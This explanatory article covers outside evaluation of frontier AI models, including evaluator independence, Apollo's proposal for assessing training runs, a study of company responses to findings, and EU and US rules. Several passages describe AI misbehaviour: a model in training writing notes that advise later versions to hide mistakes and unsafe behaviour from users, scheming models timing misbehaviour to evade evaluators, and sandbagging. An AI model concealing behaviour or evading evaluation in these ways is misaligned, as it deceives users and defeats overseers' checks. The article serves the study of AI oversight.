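More than 100 researchers and organisation leaders have signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published in September. It calls on every frontier AI company to embed several evaluation organisations, each expert in a particular area of risk. It also asks companies to let evaluators explain how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of company employees.

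Publishing evaluators' disagreements could be more useful than publishing an agreed summary. Sequitur Research and SecureBio, for example, reached different conclusions about GPT-6.2 Astra's progress in biology. If a single body had combined their findings into one rating, readers might not have learned that the result depended on which tests they trusted. Knowing about the disagreement gives OpenAI and outside researchers a reason to investigate it.

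The letter also sets conditions for independence. Evaluators shouldn't belong to the companies they assess, have other significant business with them, or receive payments that depend on their findings. They should have stable funding and protection against retaliation, including lawsuits. They should also have the same access as senior employees who do similar risk assessments, with exceptions for sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

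Two of the Forum's other conditions concern what happens to the findings. Evaluators should be able to communicate promptly with a company's board, without managers filtering the message. This makes it harder for managers to decide on a release without the board hearing about a serious objection. Evaluators should also be able to publish their evidence after a time-limited redaction process, which helps outsiders judge whether the release decision was reasonable.

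Some of the letter's signatories work for organisations that companies might hire as evaluators, including Transluce and SecureBio, although everyone signed in a personal capacity. They may gain from a rule that developers should use several evaluators, but their argument doesn't depend on this interest. The signatories ask evaluators to be open about their disagreements, but they don't give anyone the duty to judge the findings as a whole. A developer could therefore emphasise the most favourable report, even if all the reports were excellent.

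The Forum treats common terms for evaluators as a partial solution. Its AEF-1 standard sets out conditions that different evaluators can use, and some have begun to adopt it. Common terms would make it harder for a developer to offer each evaluator less than the last, while still letting specialists choose different tests.

OpenAI has proposed its own terms for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four areas and seven principles, including time for companies to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is sensible for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but less justified when the finding is that a company ignored its own rules, because publishing that wouldn't help an attacker.

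### Why the finished model may not be enough

Dividing the work among more evaluators won't help much if they all get access to the model too late. Developers usually give outsiders a model that is finished or nearly finished. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that access at that stage may not be enough to detect scheming.

Apollo reasons that a scheming model can evade detection at the end of training only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and researchers cannot understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other situations. If either condition fails, evaluators have a chance of finding clear evidence. A model might meet both conditions by the end of training but not earlier, when its bad behaviour was clumsier or its reasoning easier to follow.

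Earlier versions of a model can behave in ways that users of the final product wouldn't see. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, while still in training, had started writing notes advising later versions of itself to conceal mistakes and unsafe behaviour from users. An evaluator would want to trace this kind of warning sign through training, though it doesn't prove that the finished model was scheming.

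Apollo suggests three types of examination, each requiring different access:

- Evaluators test intermediate checkpoints. A developer can run the tests itself, or let the evaluators use the checkpoints and adapt their questions to what they find.
- Evaluators inspect the training data, including the tasks, the rewards and the model's attempts. This can show whether training actually rewarded the bad behaviour.
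- Evaluators review the developer's decisions. They look at which warning signs the developer saw, and whether it changed the training, went back to an earlier checkpoint or added new examples.

The third type bears most directly on accountability. A developer may notice alarming reasoning, train the model on examples of nicer reasoning, and carry on. Each correction can be reasonable, but after many rounds the developer may have selected for a model that no longer shows alarming reasoning, whether or not the underlying problem is gone. A record of the corrections would let an outsider see how often the developer did this and who decided to continue.

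The choice of checkpoints also matters. Suppose a warning sign is visible in only two of a training run's 20 checkpoints. An evaluator who tested five at random would have about a 45% chance of including at least one of those two. If the developer chose the five, the chance could be much lower. Testing only the final checkpoint would miss the sign unless it had lasted to the end. This is one reason limits on which models and periods evaluators can test can matter as much as the number of evaluators.

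Apollo is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training. It also says researchers haven't seen scheming emerge in real use, so nobody knows exactly how to test for it. Training data and methods are also among a developer's most valuable secrets. Evaluators can analyse bulk data on the developer's computers, where it is hard to copy much of the data, but usually only a confidentiality agreement protects an idea that someone can explain in a sentence.

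Apollo wants to do this work, so it has an interest in persuading companies and governments that they need it. But its practical case is fairly strong. Evaluators could work while training continues, so they wouldn't necessarily delay a release. They could also start with old training runs or small sections of data. Apollo expects the three examinations to need different skills and perhaps different organisations, so a developer that followed its advice would still need someone to connect the findings.

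### Do companies act on outside findings?

Even a clear finding may have no visible effect. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examined 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, universities and specialist organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

Stephen Casper and three colleagues classified 211 findings as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate public response that the company attributed to the finding. A response could be a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access.

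Companies may still have acted on some of that 86% of findings, either by fixing problems quietly or by announcing new safeguards without crediting the outside reports that prompted them. Security teams sometimes have good reasons not to describe a fix in detail. But outsiders can't hold a company to account for a response they can't identify, and a later evaluator may waste time checking a problem the company has already solved.

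The public record contains slightly more evidence of governments' responses. The researchers documented some use in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or about 19%, but only one case involved binding action. Drawing on industries such as medicine, transport and finance, they recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, correcting problems, verifying the corrections and following up.

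The headline figures don't separate narrow tests from broad assessments, so they can't show which arrangement makes companies more responsive. But they suggest that appointing one or more evaluators isn't enough. Someone must also be responsible for answering each finding by a fixed date, and someone else must check the answer.

### What the rules require

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for both separate tests and an overall judgement. Its safety chapter lists four risks that companies must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign the Code commit to state-of-the-art evaluations, which can cover what a model can do, what it tends to do, what its tools and access allow, and what effects it has.

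The company then has to decide whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, and it may proceed only if they all are. The Code doesn't require a composite score, so a company can reach the overall judgement by argument.

The company also has to leave a safety margin, or room for error, between its assessment and the level of risk it considers unacceptable. The margin must account for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model's capabilities and the possible failure of safeguards. If a company's limit is 60% on some test and its evaluators think better elicitation could add 10 points, it should treat a score of 50% as reaching the limit. Evidence of sandbagging would justify a wider margin, so under the Code companies can use one family's results when they interpret another's.

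The Code generally expects independent outside evaluators to take part, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. The company reports its conclusions to the EU's AI Office and has to assign internal responsibility for managing and overseeing the risks. No outside evaluator has to countersign the overall judgement. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign still have to meet the underlying duties in the EU's AI Act.

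California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. It must also explain how the company reviews those assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. When they release a new frontier model, developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved.

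California lets developers choose their tests and doesn't require one overall verdict in a set form or an outside evaluator's signature. However, a developer can be penalized for failing to follow its own framework or for making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The company is therefore answerable for what it publishes, even if different teams or contractors ran the tests.

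New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles California's law in relying on published frameworks. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The office could help connect incidents that separate evaluators would each see only in part.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets both California's law and the EU Code, and covers the same four risks as the Code. Using one document is efficient and lets readers find all the commitments in one place. But the duties differ. The Code requires OpenAI to decide that the overall risk is acceptable, while California mainly requires it to disclose its approach and follow it.

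California has also taken OpenAI to court. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". He accused OpenAI of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. The state has directed these allegations at the developer, which decided how to train, test and contain its models.

In the less demanding White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to independent assessments of their safety controls. The Associated Press reported that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee. It is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

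OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord. Thezvi thinks this is plausible, but notes that the announcement didn't mention Altman's stronger promise of employee-like access. So OpenAI can count four limited assessments towards the accord even though no assessor has to judge the company's safety controls as a whole.
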